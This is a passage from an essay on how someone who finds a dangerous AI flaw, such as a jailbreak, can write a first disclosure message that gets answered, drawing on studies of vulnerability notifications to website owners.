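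The obvious remedy is to pay someone to read the reports and to promise every sender an answer, even a short one, as DARPA did for abstracts of funding proposals. A paid reader would still have to sort through many false reports, but she could do it during her working hours and learn from her mistakes.

### Writing the first message

Until such readers exist, a finder can somewhat improve her chances of getting an answer. Experiments support some of the usual advice, though they tested website owners rather than AI experts, and the rest is common sense.

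The researcher should start with a short message that says which systems the finding affects, roughly what harm it could do and how she tested it. The message should also ask for the right person to contact and a secure way to send the rest. One of the six emails in the 2018 experiment was similar. It had no links or technical details and asked only for the address of whoever handled security problems. After receiving it, 13% of owners with exposed code and 9% of those with WordPress asked for the report. No other version led as many owners to open the report.

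It didn't lead to more repairs, though. About 20% of the owners with exposed code who received it fixed the problem, compared with 23% to 26% for the other versions, a difference small enough to be chance. Li and colleagues, however, found that detailed messages led to more repairs, and in a 2012 study of websites that spread malicious software, 62% of owners who got a detailed report cleaned up their sites, compared with 45% of those who got no report. For an ordinary software flaw, the finder should probably include the details from the start. The reason to leave them out of a message about a dangerous AI finding is safety, and the exposed-code experiment suggests only that leaving them out needn't discourage replies.

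Some biosecurity specialists have publicly invited people with worrying findings to contact them, and asked them to leave out the details at first. They have said they would much rather hear a mistaken worry than see a real danger spread because someone was too nervous to write. Someone who assumes that a well-known scientist will never answer may be wrong, and a busy scientist may still know which colleague to ask.

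The message should also offer evidence the recipient can easily check. Someone with a jailbreak could invite the developer to choose a mildly forbidden question and watch the model answer it. Someone with a new training method could compare its results on a hard test with those of an ordinary method, preferably after another person has reproduced them. When one of D𝜋's readers advised him to compare his network with earlier brain-inspired networks, he replied that different paradigms can't be compared. Coming from an unknown researcher, that reply is very unlikely to persuade an expert who has seen many new paradigms.

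Measurements give only limited support for including checkable evidence in a report. *Make notifications great again* (2017) describes an experiment in which owners of misconfigured name servers, the machines that translate web addresses into numbers, could see the problem demonstrated on a website. According to Stock and colleagues, owners who visited the site were more likely to fix the problem, but only about 10% visited. The visitors may also have been more conscientious to begin with. The case for checkable evidence therefore rests mostly on the triage arithmetic and on examples such as D𝜋's code.

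An intermediary can help if the recipient already trusts it. When Google warned the owners of hijacked websites through a service they had signed up for, about 80% of them cleaned up their sites, among the best results in any of these studies. Warnings sent through national response teams did much worse, and most of those teams didn't know the researchers who sent them. The German team seemed readier to forward the warnings, probably because it had dealt with the German researchers before. A finder should look for someone who knows both her and the recipient, such as a former supervisor, before trying an impressive organization that knows neither.

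No experiment tested whether writing to several recipients works better than writing to one. But the owners in the 2018 survey preferred a wide range of contact points, so a second route may work where the first fails. If each of five recipients independently had a 20% chance of answering, the chance of at least one answer would be 67%. The actual chance is lower because recipients have similar habits, so their responses aren't independent. Keeping the first message short and free of hazardous detail limits what any recipient could leak. Telling each recipient who else has received it helps prevent them from wrongly assuming that a colleague is handling it.

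Finally, the message should state a date. The best evidence for this is Project Zero's record with software companies, while the experiments provide more evidence about reminders. In 2018 the first reminder led to further repairs but the second didn't, although people kept opening reports. In 2016 most of the repairs that followed a warning came within five days of someone opening the report, so the researchers recommended sending reminders more often than every two weeks.

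If the affected company can fix the flaw, the finder can tell it when she intends to publish. She shouldn't threaten to publish a dangerous method that nobody can fix, but she can give a date on which she will take the report to somebody else, and name that person if she thinks it will help.
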